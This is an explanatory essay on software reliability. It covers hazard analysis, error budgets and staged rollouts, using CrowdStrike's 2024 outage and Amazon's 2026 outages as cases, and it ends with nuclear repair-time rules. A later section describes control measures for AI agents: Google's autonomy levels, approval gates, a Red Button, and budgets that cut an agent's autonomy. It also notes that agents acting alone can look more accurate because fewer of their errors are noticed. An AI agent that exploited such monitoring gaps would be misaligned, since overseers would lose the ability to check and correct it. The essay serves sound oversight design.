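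Studies from outside Google give mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. STPA produced more safety requirements but took longer. Having more requirements doesn't necessarily make a system safer, though, and students may work differently from experienced engineers. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied STPA and FMEA, one of the same older methods, to a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA examines how each part might fail, and it gave similar results to STPA. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* cites two comparisons for autonomous ships that favored STPA,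 and one for automatic car brakes in which every method had advantages and disadvantages.

These studies compare what the methods find, but they don't show whether the methods prevent accidents. At the 2020 workshop, the engineer who writes Surfing Complexity asked Leveson and Thomas whether they knew of an accident in any system designed with STPA. They didn't, which worried the engineer, because every method has weaknesses and nobody had yet found STPA's. The absence of known accidents could also mean that STPA works very well, or that nobody has kept track.

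The same engineer doubts that anyone could draw a complete diagram of software that changes every day. Fixing one hazard also changes the system and may introduce another. A fast-moving developer would therefore have to keep repeating the analysis. However, a diagram with only a dozen boxes may stay accurate longer than one that shows every program.

### No number for when to stop

Google has nevertheless given the approach a prominent place in its standard text. The third chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is about safety engineering for software, while the third chapter of the first edition made the case for error budgets. The new chapter explains how to prevent incidents, including outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.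 Google still uses error budgets and lists them among the methods that have kept its failures rare.

Hazard analysis gives a team a list of things to fix, but no threshold for when to stop releasing. If a team finds 200 dangerous scenarios and fixes 150, it still can't tell from the list whether it may ship next week. The team could set a limit on unfixed scenarios, but a more thorough search would then bring it closer to the limit, and it could most easily stay within the limit by no longer searching.

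Leveson is unlikely to see this as a defect. In a talk described in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she argued that hazard analysis can only find problems and can never prove that none exist. She also considers it useless to calculate the probability of an accident. Klein's objection is more practical: an accurate probability requires many samples, and rare losses don't provide them. (Anyone estimating the risk of catastrophic harm from AI has the same difficulty.)

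Google ranks scenarios by how many ways they can occur and, more importantly, by what it would cost to prevent them. Klein suggests that 20% of the cost might remove 80% of the problems. On Google's podcast, Snover contrasts this with the approach at MIT, where people have nuclear plants and aircraft carriers in mind and expect engineers to solve every problem. He says that doesn't work for commercial software. Google's approach is a sensible way to use engineers' time, but it is hard to reconcile with a budget of zero, because a team that leaves the expensive fixes undone accepts some risk of a loss it calls unacceptable and hasn't said how large that risk is.

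Ranking can also bring back the reliance on past failures that the method should overcome. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a study of a radiotherapy system, ranked scenarios by how much they interested the hospital department. One of the two main reasons for interest was recent experience with the system.

Error budgets also have the advantage that monitoring software tracks them automatically, while hazard analysis happens only if people make time for it. Google's first three-day workshop on the method filled up within days, but Holthaus reports that only about half of the registrants came, and most people who have attended didn't go on to analyze their own systems. Klein says that even teams that start rarely have time to finish, usually because they find so much in the first 20% of the analysis.

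A team can still turn individual findings into rules for stopping. For example, Google could require the people who run a service to confirm any large quota cut before it takes effect. This release gate would apply even if none of the error budget had been spent, and nobody would need to estimate a probability. But it would cover only a hazard that somebody had already found, and somebody would need the authority to enforce it when it delayed a launch.

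## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and staged rollout

A staged rollout sends a change to a few machines before the rest, so it limits the damage even from faults that nobody foresaw, which hazard analysis does not do. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to all its customers at once and crashed millions of Windows computers. The company had long released its program code in stages, but not files of this kind.

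### How a staged rollout works

Engineers first install the new version on a small group of machines, called the canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a bad release fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of the service's requests fail. With a 99.9% objective, that is a burn rate of 10, which would use up a full 30-day error budget in three days. If the release handled all the traffic, the burn rate would be 200 and the budget would last less than four hours.

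An overall error rate of 1% can be hard to tell from ordinary trouble, so engineers measure the canary separately and compare it with machines that still run the old version. Comparing it with last weekend's figures would be misleading if people use the service differently on weekdays. *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, recommends setting up a comparison group at the same time as the canary, with the same size and traffic. Otherwise engineers might blame the new version for something that happens whenever a machine restarts.

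Then they wait, since some faults appear only under heavy load or when somebody uses a rare feature. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's typical waiting times: at least one hour after the first small stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. Amazon may also require a minimum number of requests, because waiting doesn't test a function if nobody uses it. Frequent releases leave less time to wait. Google advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each.

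If the canary does clearly worse than the comparison group, software halts the rollout and restores the old version, or alerts an engineer. Otherwise, the new version goes to a larger group. *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes Google's automatic system, which checks only for a difference between the two groups, not whether either is healthy. This can be a problem when the groups share a database, because a bad canary may slow down both. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against its objective.

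### How large a canary has to be

Suppose a company releases a faulty new version to a million machines in four stages. The table shows how many machines would have crashed by the end of each stage if the fault crashes every machine that gets the new version, and how many if it crashes one in 1,000.

| Machines with the new version | Crashes if the fault hits all of them | Expected crashes if it hits 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one crash in the second case |
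|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | Practically certain |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically certain |

A fault that hits every machine is obvious at the first stage, and an immediate halt spares 99.9% of the machines. The rarer fault is easier to miss. The chance that at least one of *n* machines crashes is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

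so a canary of 1,000 machines would show nothing more than a third of the time. It takes about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of one crash, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

One crash may not be enough to stop a release, because computers also crash for other reasons. If one machine in 1,000 would have crashed that day anyway and the update crashes another one in 1,000, a canary of 3,000 machines would have about six crashes and an equally large group without the update about three. That difference could easily be chance. With 30,000 machines in each group, the figures would be about 60 and 30, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

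This arithmetic also holds only if the canary resembles the rest of the machines. If a fault affects only one model of laptop and the canary contains none, enlarging the canary without adding that model won't reveal the fault.

### A 21st field and 20 values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a customer's computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new code for the sensor, and several times a day it sends out content files that specify what suspicious behavior the existing code should look for.

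According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault began with a new type of detection rule that the company added to the sensor in February 2024. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch, partly because the 21st field contained a wildcard in all 12 automated test cases and in the first four rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one.

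On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value in the 21st field. An automatic validator had checked the file against the definition, which had 21 fields, and passed it. But the sensor's list held only 20 values, and when the sensor tried to read a 21st, it reached an invalid memory address and Windows crashed. The sensor's code lacked a routine check to stop it from reading past the end of the list.

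For 142 days, the sensor had been in a hazard state in which an ordinary-looking file could crash it. CrowdStrike had no failures of this kind to count during that time, and the success of the four earlier rules had made the company more confident. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists that success among the reasons for sending out the July file, along with a stress test in March and trust in the validator.

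### Why withdrawing the file wasn't enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been offline. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft based this estimate on crash reports that customers had shared and later admitted that the true number was almost certainly higher, as Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024) reported.

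Many of these computers couldn't download the corrected file because they crashed each time they started. The sensor loads early to catch malicious software that also loads early, so the computers had little time to download anything before crashing. BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations* describes administrators restarting machines up to 15 times in the hope of getting the corrected file, or going to each machine to delete the faulty file by hand. Some also had to find the recovery keys for encrypted disks. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the problem around the clock (Microsoft, 2024).

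CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on July 22. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the usual weekly variation. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September, members described grounded flights, canceled surgeries and emergency call centers that couldn't take calls. One cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix of $5.4 billion in losses.

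A canary would have been very effective against this fault. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of event, so even a few dozen ordinary machines would probably have revealed it quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in 1,000 of the 8.5 million devices, administrators would still have had to repair 8,500 by hand.

### The files that didn't count as code

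CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for new program code. It tested the code in several ways, installed it on its own computers, released it to early adopters and only then offered it to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Microsoft certified each new version of the sensor, using the content files that were current at the time.

None of these precautions applied to a new content file. CrowdStrike stress-tested the first rule of each type but relied on the validator, an automatic check, for later ones. It sent each file to all customers in one session, without first checking how it affected real machines. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told the House hearing that content updates had not "been treated as code because they were strictly configuration information." He also said staff had followed the process.

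There was already plenty of evidence that configuration changes were risky. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of incidents from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% of outages to new program versions and 31% to configuration changes. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun releasing its updates in stages.

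Meyers defended CrowdStrike by citing its record. He said the company had used its validator for over a decade and sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day. At 10 a day for ten years, that would be about 36,500 updates. But if one update in 12,000 were disastrous, or about one every three years at that pace, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through the whole decade without one. The record also gives little evidence about the safety of a file that uses a field no earlier file had used.

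The better argument for sending content to everyone at once is speed. Attackers change their methods quickly, and customers don't have the protection of a new rule until they receive it. This is a reason to keep the wait short, but it doesn't justify having none. Holding most customers back for an hour would have left them without protection against the newest threats for one more hour. Microsoft takes much longer over similar data for Azure Front Door, its network for delivering websites and other online services. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that the service updates attack signatures daily, in several stages, with a wait of more than 12 hours.

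### What CrowdStrike changed

Within eight days of the outage, CrowdStrike added the missing check to the sensor and changed its build software to compare the number of fields with the number of values. It also began testing every new rule, not just the first of each type, and hired two outside firms to review its code. These measures address this fault and others like it.

More generally, CrowdStrike now treats content files as code. It releases them first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to other customers, waiting at each stage to collect measurements. Meyers told the committee that this hadn't reduced the number of updates, and IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) also put the number at 10 to 12 a day. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep releasing updates quickly, but if the canaries run one at a time, each gets only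 about two hours.

Customers can now choose which of their machines get new content early, later or not at all. CrowdStrike can't overrule them, even for an urgent threat. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that the sensor becomes less effective over time if users pause the updates. Customer choice could also make the canary stage less likely to catch faults. Meyers recommended early adoption for test systems, but a hospital's test machines may not resemble the ones in its operating rooms. If most customers prefer to wait, too few machines may get the update early to reveal a rare fault.

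The US cybersecurity agency drew a similar lesson in guidance written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security agency (CISA, 2024). The guidance recommends that all code and configuration changes go through the same phases and that teams have something like an emergency stop button. It also asks companies to treat near misses as real incidents and to take extra care when they can't automate the rollback. The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary, and most of it came too late to protect CrowdStrike's customers from the July update.

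### When the canary looks healthy

A staged rollout works only if the harm from a bad update appears during the wait between stages, affects the canary machines, and can be undone. CrowdStrike's fault met the first two conditions almost perfectly, but undoing the harm took a great deal of labor.

Staged rollout can miss a fault that causes harm only after the health checks have finished, as happened with Azure Front Door on October 29, 2025. Microsoft released new program code for the service over two to three weeks but sent customers' configuration changes around the world in 5 to 10 minutes, in stages with automatic health checks at each one. An incompatible configuration passed every check because the crash happened in a cleanup task that ran afterwards. By then the configuration had reached the whole network, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" copy, which engineers would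 use for a rollback.

Restarting the affected servers meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours. The Stack reported that the outage disrupted at least 20 Azure services and took Microsoft more than eight hours to fix completely. Microsoft then blocked all configuration changes for a week, much like a release freeze, while it added safeguards.

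Part of Microsoft's solution was to make the harm appear sooner. Servers now finish processing a configuration before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show up within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also lengthened the waits, so a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network. It planned to shorten this again once each server had a separate process, called the Food Taster, to try every new configuration first. But engineers can't choose the right waiting time for a delay they don't know about. If the company with a million machines spends one day on each stage, a fault that takes a month to appear will be on every machine before it appears.

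People can also bypass the stages. Three weeks before that outage, Azure Front Door's protection system had blocked another bad configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual cleanup. The configuration spread and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. After a separate incident, Microsoft promised in its *Azure status history* that paused operating system updates would resume in stages instead of on many machines at once. As with CrowdStrike's content files, the engineers had designed good stages for the changes they expected, but those stages didn't cover every way a change could reach production.

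Harm outside the canary is harder to deal with, because running the canary longer doesn't reveal it. A navigation app might test a new routing rule that sends drivers past a school. The drivers in the canary would arrive sooner and the app's measurements would improve, even if the extra traffic endangered children. The navigation app Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That is a large share for a fairly simple precaution, but preventing the rest requires other safeguards.

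A small first stage reduces the number of victims even when the harm can't be undone, provided that each machine harms only its own user. Google's calculation of a canary's benefit explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks, which a rollback can stop but not reverse. A developer can withdraw an AI model from its own servers but can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Harm can also spread between machines. A computer worm that escapes from a canary of one machine can do as much damage as one that starts on a thousand.

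## Amazon's outages of March 2026 and AI-assisted changes

Approval rules, like staged rollouts, only protect a service from changes that go through them. On March 5, 2026, Amazon's retail site broke down for about six hours after someone made a change without following the company's formal documentation and approval process. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported a problem to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

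Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the March 5 outage, according to internal documents that Business Insider reported on and NDTV summarized. On March 2, customers had seen wrong delivery times at checkout. That fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents within a week.

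March 5 accounted for 98% of the orders lost on March 2 and March 5, although the two outages would count equally in a simple tally of incidents. The documents linked only the March 2 outage to AI.

An error budget might not have prevented the larger outage, on March 5. With a 99.9% objective, the errors of March 2 would have used up the budget only if the store received fewer than 1.6 billion requests over the budget period, and a store of Amazon's size probably receives many more. Even if the budget had run out, a release freeze works only if engineers obey it or the release software enforces it, and whoever made the March 5 change had already bypassed one process, knowingly or not.

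### What AI had to do with it

On March 10, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note and an email, and its report set off a public dispute with Amazon, which responded on its own website. *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* (Tom's Hardware) and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describe the newspaper's findings.

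| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon add an approval rule for AI? | Senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No |
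| What kind of meeting was it? | A usually optional meeting that Treadwell asked staff to attend | A routine weekly review |

These accounts are largely compatible. Amazon's reply covers a few outages within one week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code. In the one incident that Amazon concedes, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have. The outage seems to have required both the bad advice and the lack of containment, so either could be called the cause.

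The two sides contradict each other on senior approval. Amazon says the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims, but commentators had already repeated the rule, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents it as fact in its advice to business leaders.

The briefing note is also hard to interpret. The Financial Times, which saw two versions, reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The author may have decided that the reference was wrong, or somebody may have found it embarrassing because Amazon was pressing its engineers to use these tools. Amazon has an obvious interest in the milder account, but a phrase from a deleted passage is weak evidence for the stronger one.

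AI could also have contributed without giving anyone bad advice. If it helps engineers produce more changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less attention and engineers have more reason to skip review. NDTV reports that the extra code caused problems for Amazon's usual reviews, but nobody has shown that this is why the March 5 change bypassed the approval process.

### A budget or a reaction?

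Treadwell responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers and include ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two people to review each change to these systems, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, some using AI agents and some using fixed rules.

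These requirements applied whether or not AI had helped with a change, which may explain how Amazon could tighten its reviews and still deny that it had introduced a new approval rule for engineers who use AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial.

The reset was a reaction, not a budget, because an executive chose the consequence only after millions of customers had failed to place orders. By Treadwell's own account the trend had begun in the third quarter of 2025, at least five months earlier. A rule like the one in Thurgood's example policy, which requires work on the cause after any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, might have made someone act during those months. (Amazon reviews its store's performance every week and may well have internal targets that it doesn't publish. If so, they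 didn't lead to a reset any sooner.)

The restrictions' fixed length of 90 days is another sign that they did not come from an error budget. Ninety days is a guess about how long the repairs will take. An error budget would have kept the restrictions in place until the site was reliable again.

The reset, however, improves on the standard release freeze in two ways. It covered only the systems where a mistake would do the most damage, and it slowed changes instead of stopping them. Developers could keep releasing, so fewer changes would pile up than during a freeze. A company could write the same measures into an error budget policy, for example by requiring two reviewers once half the budget is gone.

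### Does speed cost stability?

For years, surveys by DORA, a Google research program on software development, found that the teams that released most often also tended to have fewer failed releases and to recover from them faster, although more changes would seem likely to cause more failures. One explanation is that frequent releases are small, and small changes are easier to test and undo. Another is that skilled teams with good tests can release both often and reliably, in which case a weak team would not become more stable just by releasing faster.

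AI seems to have upset this pattern. *AI Impact Brief*, a vendor's summary, reports that in DORA's 2024 results a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput (how much software a team delivers) and a 7.2% drop in stability. It quotes Laura Tacho, who attributes the risk to larger changes rather than "garbage code." When an assistant writes hundreds of lines in a minute, it is tempting to release them together, but the team then loses the advantage of small steps.

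The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, 90% of whom used AI at work. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that this time AI adoption went with higher throughput. However, stability had not recovered. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. Yet 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code. They could be right and stability could still suffer, if the code is better line by line but there is much more of it.

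*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI amplifies whatever an organization already does well or badly. DORA published a report on the financial returns from AI in May 2026. Judging by DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA reached much the same conclusion and described a dip in productivity in the first one to three months before output climbs.

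These findings are correlations in what people report about their own teams, so they don't prove that AI makes software less stable. A company under pressure to ship may both adopt AI and cut back on testing, and the survey would then show a link between AI and failures that the pressure caused. The change between 2024 and 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the tools improved and people learned to use them. Still, the link between AI and instability looks more reliable than the link with throughput, because it appeared in both years while the throughput link changed direction.

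A team can become less reliable even if its individual changes are no worse than before. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% objective, which gives it an error budget of 10,000 failed requests. Routine faults cause 5,000 errors. One release in 20 is bad, and each bad release causes 800 errors before someone rolls it back.

| Releases in four weeks | Bad releases | Errors from bad releases | All errors | Share of budget used |
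|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 200 | 10 | 8,000 | 13,000 | 130% |
| 400 | 20 | 16,000 | 21,000 | 210% |

At 200 releases, the team has to make bad releases rarer or catch them sooner. At 400, the budget allows only 250 errors per bad release, less than a third of the original 800. Increases of this size are realistic. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI more than doubled the number of code changes that Spotify merges each month. The company reviewed its reliability controls because of the higher volume, not because of outages.

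An error budget has an advantage here because it works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the code. A team that had used 130% of its budget would have to slow down even if Amazon and the Financial Times were still arguing about how many incidents involved AI.

A manager who only counts changes sees the benefit of AI but not this downside. Seven months after the outages, Terkowitz (2026) addressed this in a memo to Amazon's engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Terkowitz puts AI at the center of their work but calls counts of AI usage and code changes deeply flawed measures that could raise costs and complexity if they became targets. Amazon has used such counts anyway because long-term results are slow to appear and hard to measure, and it trusts its engineers' sense of ownership to prevent the damage.

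### Whether more reviewers can keep up

Amazon's two-reviewer rule may be hard to sustain. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe Google's preparations for up to four times as many code changes. They expect that reviewers reading every line at that volume will tire and start approving changes without really checking them. They want engineers to review designs and policies instead, before an AI writes the code. They also require a separate AI agent to define the tests, so that the coding and testing agents are less likely to share a blind spot.

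More changes can also weaken the other safeguards. If a team that runs one canary at a time goes from 20 releases a day to 80, the time available for each canary falls from 72 minutes to 18. Rolling back gets riskier too, because the old version may lack dozens of later changes, including security fixes. Google's answer is to switch off only the faulty feature, or to have AI write a quick repair. Switching off the feature is fairly safe if the switch already exists, but a quick repair is another change that people have had little time to examine.

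Amazon's approach was probably the sensible one for 90 days and 335 systems, because it needed no new technology and could start at once. It would be much less convincing as a permanent rule for a company whose output keeps growing.

### Limits on what AI agents may do

AI agents now also respond to outages, and Google uses error budgets to help decide when they may act alone. Google defines five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent manages a whole incident and changes its plan as it goes. At L1 the agent investigates and a person does the rest. At L2 it also carries out the repair, but only after a person approves. At L3 it acts without approval in well-defined situations. Google's main repair agent, AI Operator, works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations.

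To move traffic away from a group of machines, for example, AI Operator has to send a request to a separate control system, which first simulates the action and checks that it addresses an open incident and doesn't conflict with another repair. Google also assesses the risk of each action based on current conditions, including the remaining error budget, the releases under way and the time of day, since moving traffic may be harmless at night but dangerous at the regional peak. If the risk is too high, the control system downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and refers it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every action in progress or withdraws L3 permission from all agents at once.

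Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how much weight the remaining budget gets, and the right weight isn't obvious. A nearly empty budget is a good reason to require approval for an agent that releases new features, but when an agent is repairing an outage, waiting for approval uses up more of the budget. During a complete outage, a service with a 99.9% objective loses 23% of its 30-day budget while it waits ten minutes for an engineer. A bad repair could use up even more. But requiring approval whenever the budget is low would slow repairs when further downtime is most likely to exceed the budget.

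*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) goes further and makes an agent's autonomy depend directly on its own error budget. The budget is calculated as Google does it, but counts bad decisions instead of failed requests. Invented actions, policy breaches, steps outside the agent's assigned scope, cost overruns and ordinary failures all use it up. While plenty of the budget remains, the agent may do more by itself. As it shrinks, people review more of the agent's work, and once it is gone, the agent can't gain any more autonomy.

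If an agent decides on 20,000 refund requests in four weeks and its objective is 99.5% correct decisions, its error budget is 100 mistakes. The company might let it pay refunds of up to $200 without approval while more than 50 mistakes remain, and up to $50 after that. Once the budget is used up, a person would have to approve every refund.

In the first week the agent makes 20 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, a burn rate of 0.8, and keeps its $200 limit. Then someone changes its instructions, and it makes 45 mistakes in the second week, a burn rate of 1.8. The limit drops to $50 on the fifth day of that week, when the total reaches 50 mistakes. If nobody finds the cause, the budget runs out late in the third week. Lowering the limit is gentler than a release freeze. It also happens earlier, with half the budget left, and doesn't require a meeting to decide whether to trust the agent.

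The scheme depends on people noticing the agent's mistakes, and the agent's autonomy affects how many they notice. Suppose reviewers who approve each refund catch 90% of its errors. When the agent acts alone, the company relies on complaints, and customers who receive money they weren't owed rarely complain. If only 30% of errors come to light that way, the company would count 90 of every 100 mistakes with review but only 30 without it. The agent would therefore appear to make fewer mistakes when it had more autonomy, and the rule would then give it even more.

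To avoid this, the company could check a random sample of decisions at every level of autonomy and base the budget only on that sample. The sample would have to be fairly large. In 1,000 decisions, an agent that meets the 99.5% objective would make about five mistakes and one with twice the permitted error rate would make about ten, and chance could easily hide that difference.

The budget also counts a $5 mistake the same as a ruinous one. To deal with this, Telukunta and colleagues separately require a person to approve any action with serious consequences before the agent takes it. That seems right, although somebody has to recognize those actions in advance. In their three studies, they classify past agent failures, existing tools and public deployments, but they don't test whether tying autonomy to a budget prevents harm.

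Neither form of budget would have restricted the AI tool in the incident that Amazon acknowledges. The tool had only given advice, which is L1 in Google's terms, and the engineer acted with their own permissions. The control system in Google's design is more relevant to that case because it checks spare capacity and limits the pace of changes before it moves any traffic, whether an agent or a person makes the request. It could therefore also contain the mistake of an engineer who had read the wrong wiki page.

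## Repair time at US nuclear plants as a budget of accident probability

An error budget counts failures after they happen, so it can't limit an accident that must not happen even once. For one such accident, the melting of a reactor's core, US nuclear plants budget the probability instead. When safety equipment breaks or needs maintenance, a plant may keep the reactor running until the added chance of core damage reaches 1 in 100,000, so it can use up the budget even if no accident happens.

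The older rule, which still applies by default, gives each piece of equipment a fixed repair time. Reactors have spare safety equipment, such as two emergency generators where one would be enough, and a plant's license states how long the reactor may run without the spare, typically three or seven days. If the repair takes longer, the operators normally must shut the reactor down. Engineers originally set these times by judgment, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

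Since 2007 the NRC has accepted an alternative called a risk-informed completion time, which the plant calculates from the state of all its equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published the method as NEI 06-09. At an advisory committee discussion in 2006, an NRC staff member called it probably the most aggressive of several plans to base such rules on risk. The method has since become normal practice. By September 2025, companhad applied to use it at 71 reactors and the NRC had approved 65, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The country has a little over 90 operating reactors.

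The industry has a financial interest in being allowed more time for repairs, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, but there is also a safety argument. EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), a draft of the method by the power industry's research institute, argues that flexible times let a plant do the most important repairs first and avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Shutting down a reactor carries some risk, especially while part of its safety equipment is out of service.

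### From a power cut to a meltdown

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a meltdown would occur at a plant that has never had one. The method combines the frequencies of more ordinary failures. Engineers first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system depending on whether that system works. Some branches end with the reactor safely cooled and others with a damaged core.

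To find the probability that a safety system fails, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. A generator fails if its battery is dead or a fuel valve sticks, so engineers add those two probabilities, as long as they are small. The plant loses all its emergency power only if both generators fail, so engineers multiply the generators' failure probabilities.

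Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and then needs one of its two generators. Each fails to start 1 time in 50. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 2,500. But both might contain the same defective part or run on the same bad fuel, so engineers add a probability for shared causes, which here raises the total to 1 in 1,000. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats.

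frequency of core damage = 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 per year

Now a crew takes one generator away for repair. The other still fails 1 time in 50:

frequency of core damage = 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000 per year

The risk from this kind of accident is now 20 times as high, although the plant still has power and the reactor is running normally. The plant is in a hazard state, and the calculation measures how severe it is.

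Real models contain many such sequences, including some that start with fires or floods. The plant's core damage frequency is the sum of their frequencies. Plants also calculate the frequency of a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

### How long a repair may take

What counts against the budget is the increase in frequency multiplied by the time it lasts, as EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) explains:

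added probability = (frequency during the repair − normal frequency) × time

The time allowed for a repair is the limit divided by the increase in core damage frequency above normal, meaning the frequency with no equipment out of service. If a repair raises the frequency by 1 in 1,000 per year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows a hundredth of a year, or about 3.7 days. If it raises the frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year, the same limit allows a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days.

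However, the plant doesn't get 36.5 days, because no calculated time may exceed 30 days, a maximum called the backstop. The backstop would also apply to the generator in the example, whose absence adds slightly less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving these applications, gives the full set of limits. They come from NEI 06-09 and two NRC guides, 1.174 on changes in risk and 1.177 on repair times.

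| What the plant calculates | Limit for core damage | Limit for a large early release | What the limit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency at any moment | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year | The plant may not go above it voluntarily |
| Probability added during one repair | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The repair time ends |
| One-tenth of that | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | The plant must take compensating measures |
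| Risk added by all extended repairs, averaged over a year | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | The plant must correct its future practice |
| Total frequency for the plant | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year | The plant must show that it is below this |

Under the limit in the first row, operators couldn't choose to do the 3.7-day repair while the reactor was running, because the increase of 1 in 1,000 per year comes on top of the plant's normal frequency and puts the total over the limit. They could only face such a repair with the reactor running if something broke.

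When the increase is less than about 1.2 in 10,000 per year, the backstop gives every repair 30 days, however small the risk. For planned work, the core damage calculation therefore sets the time only when the increase is between that figure and about 1 in 1,000 per year.

The calculation can lengthen the fixed repair time but isn't always worth doing. In the 3.7-day case, the plant gains about 16 hours if the fixed time is three days and nothing if it is seven.

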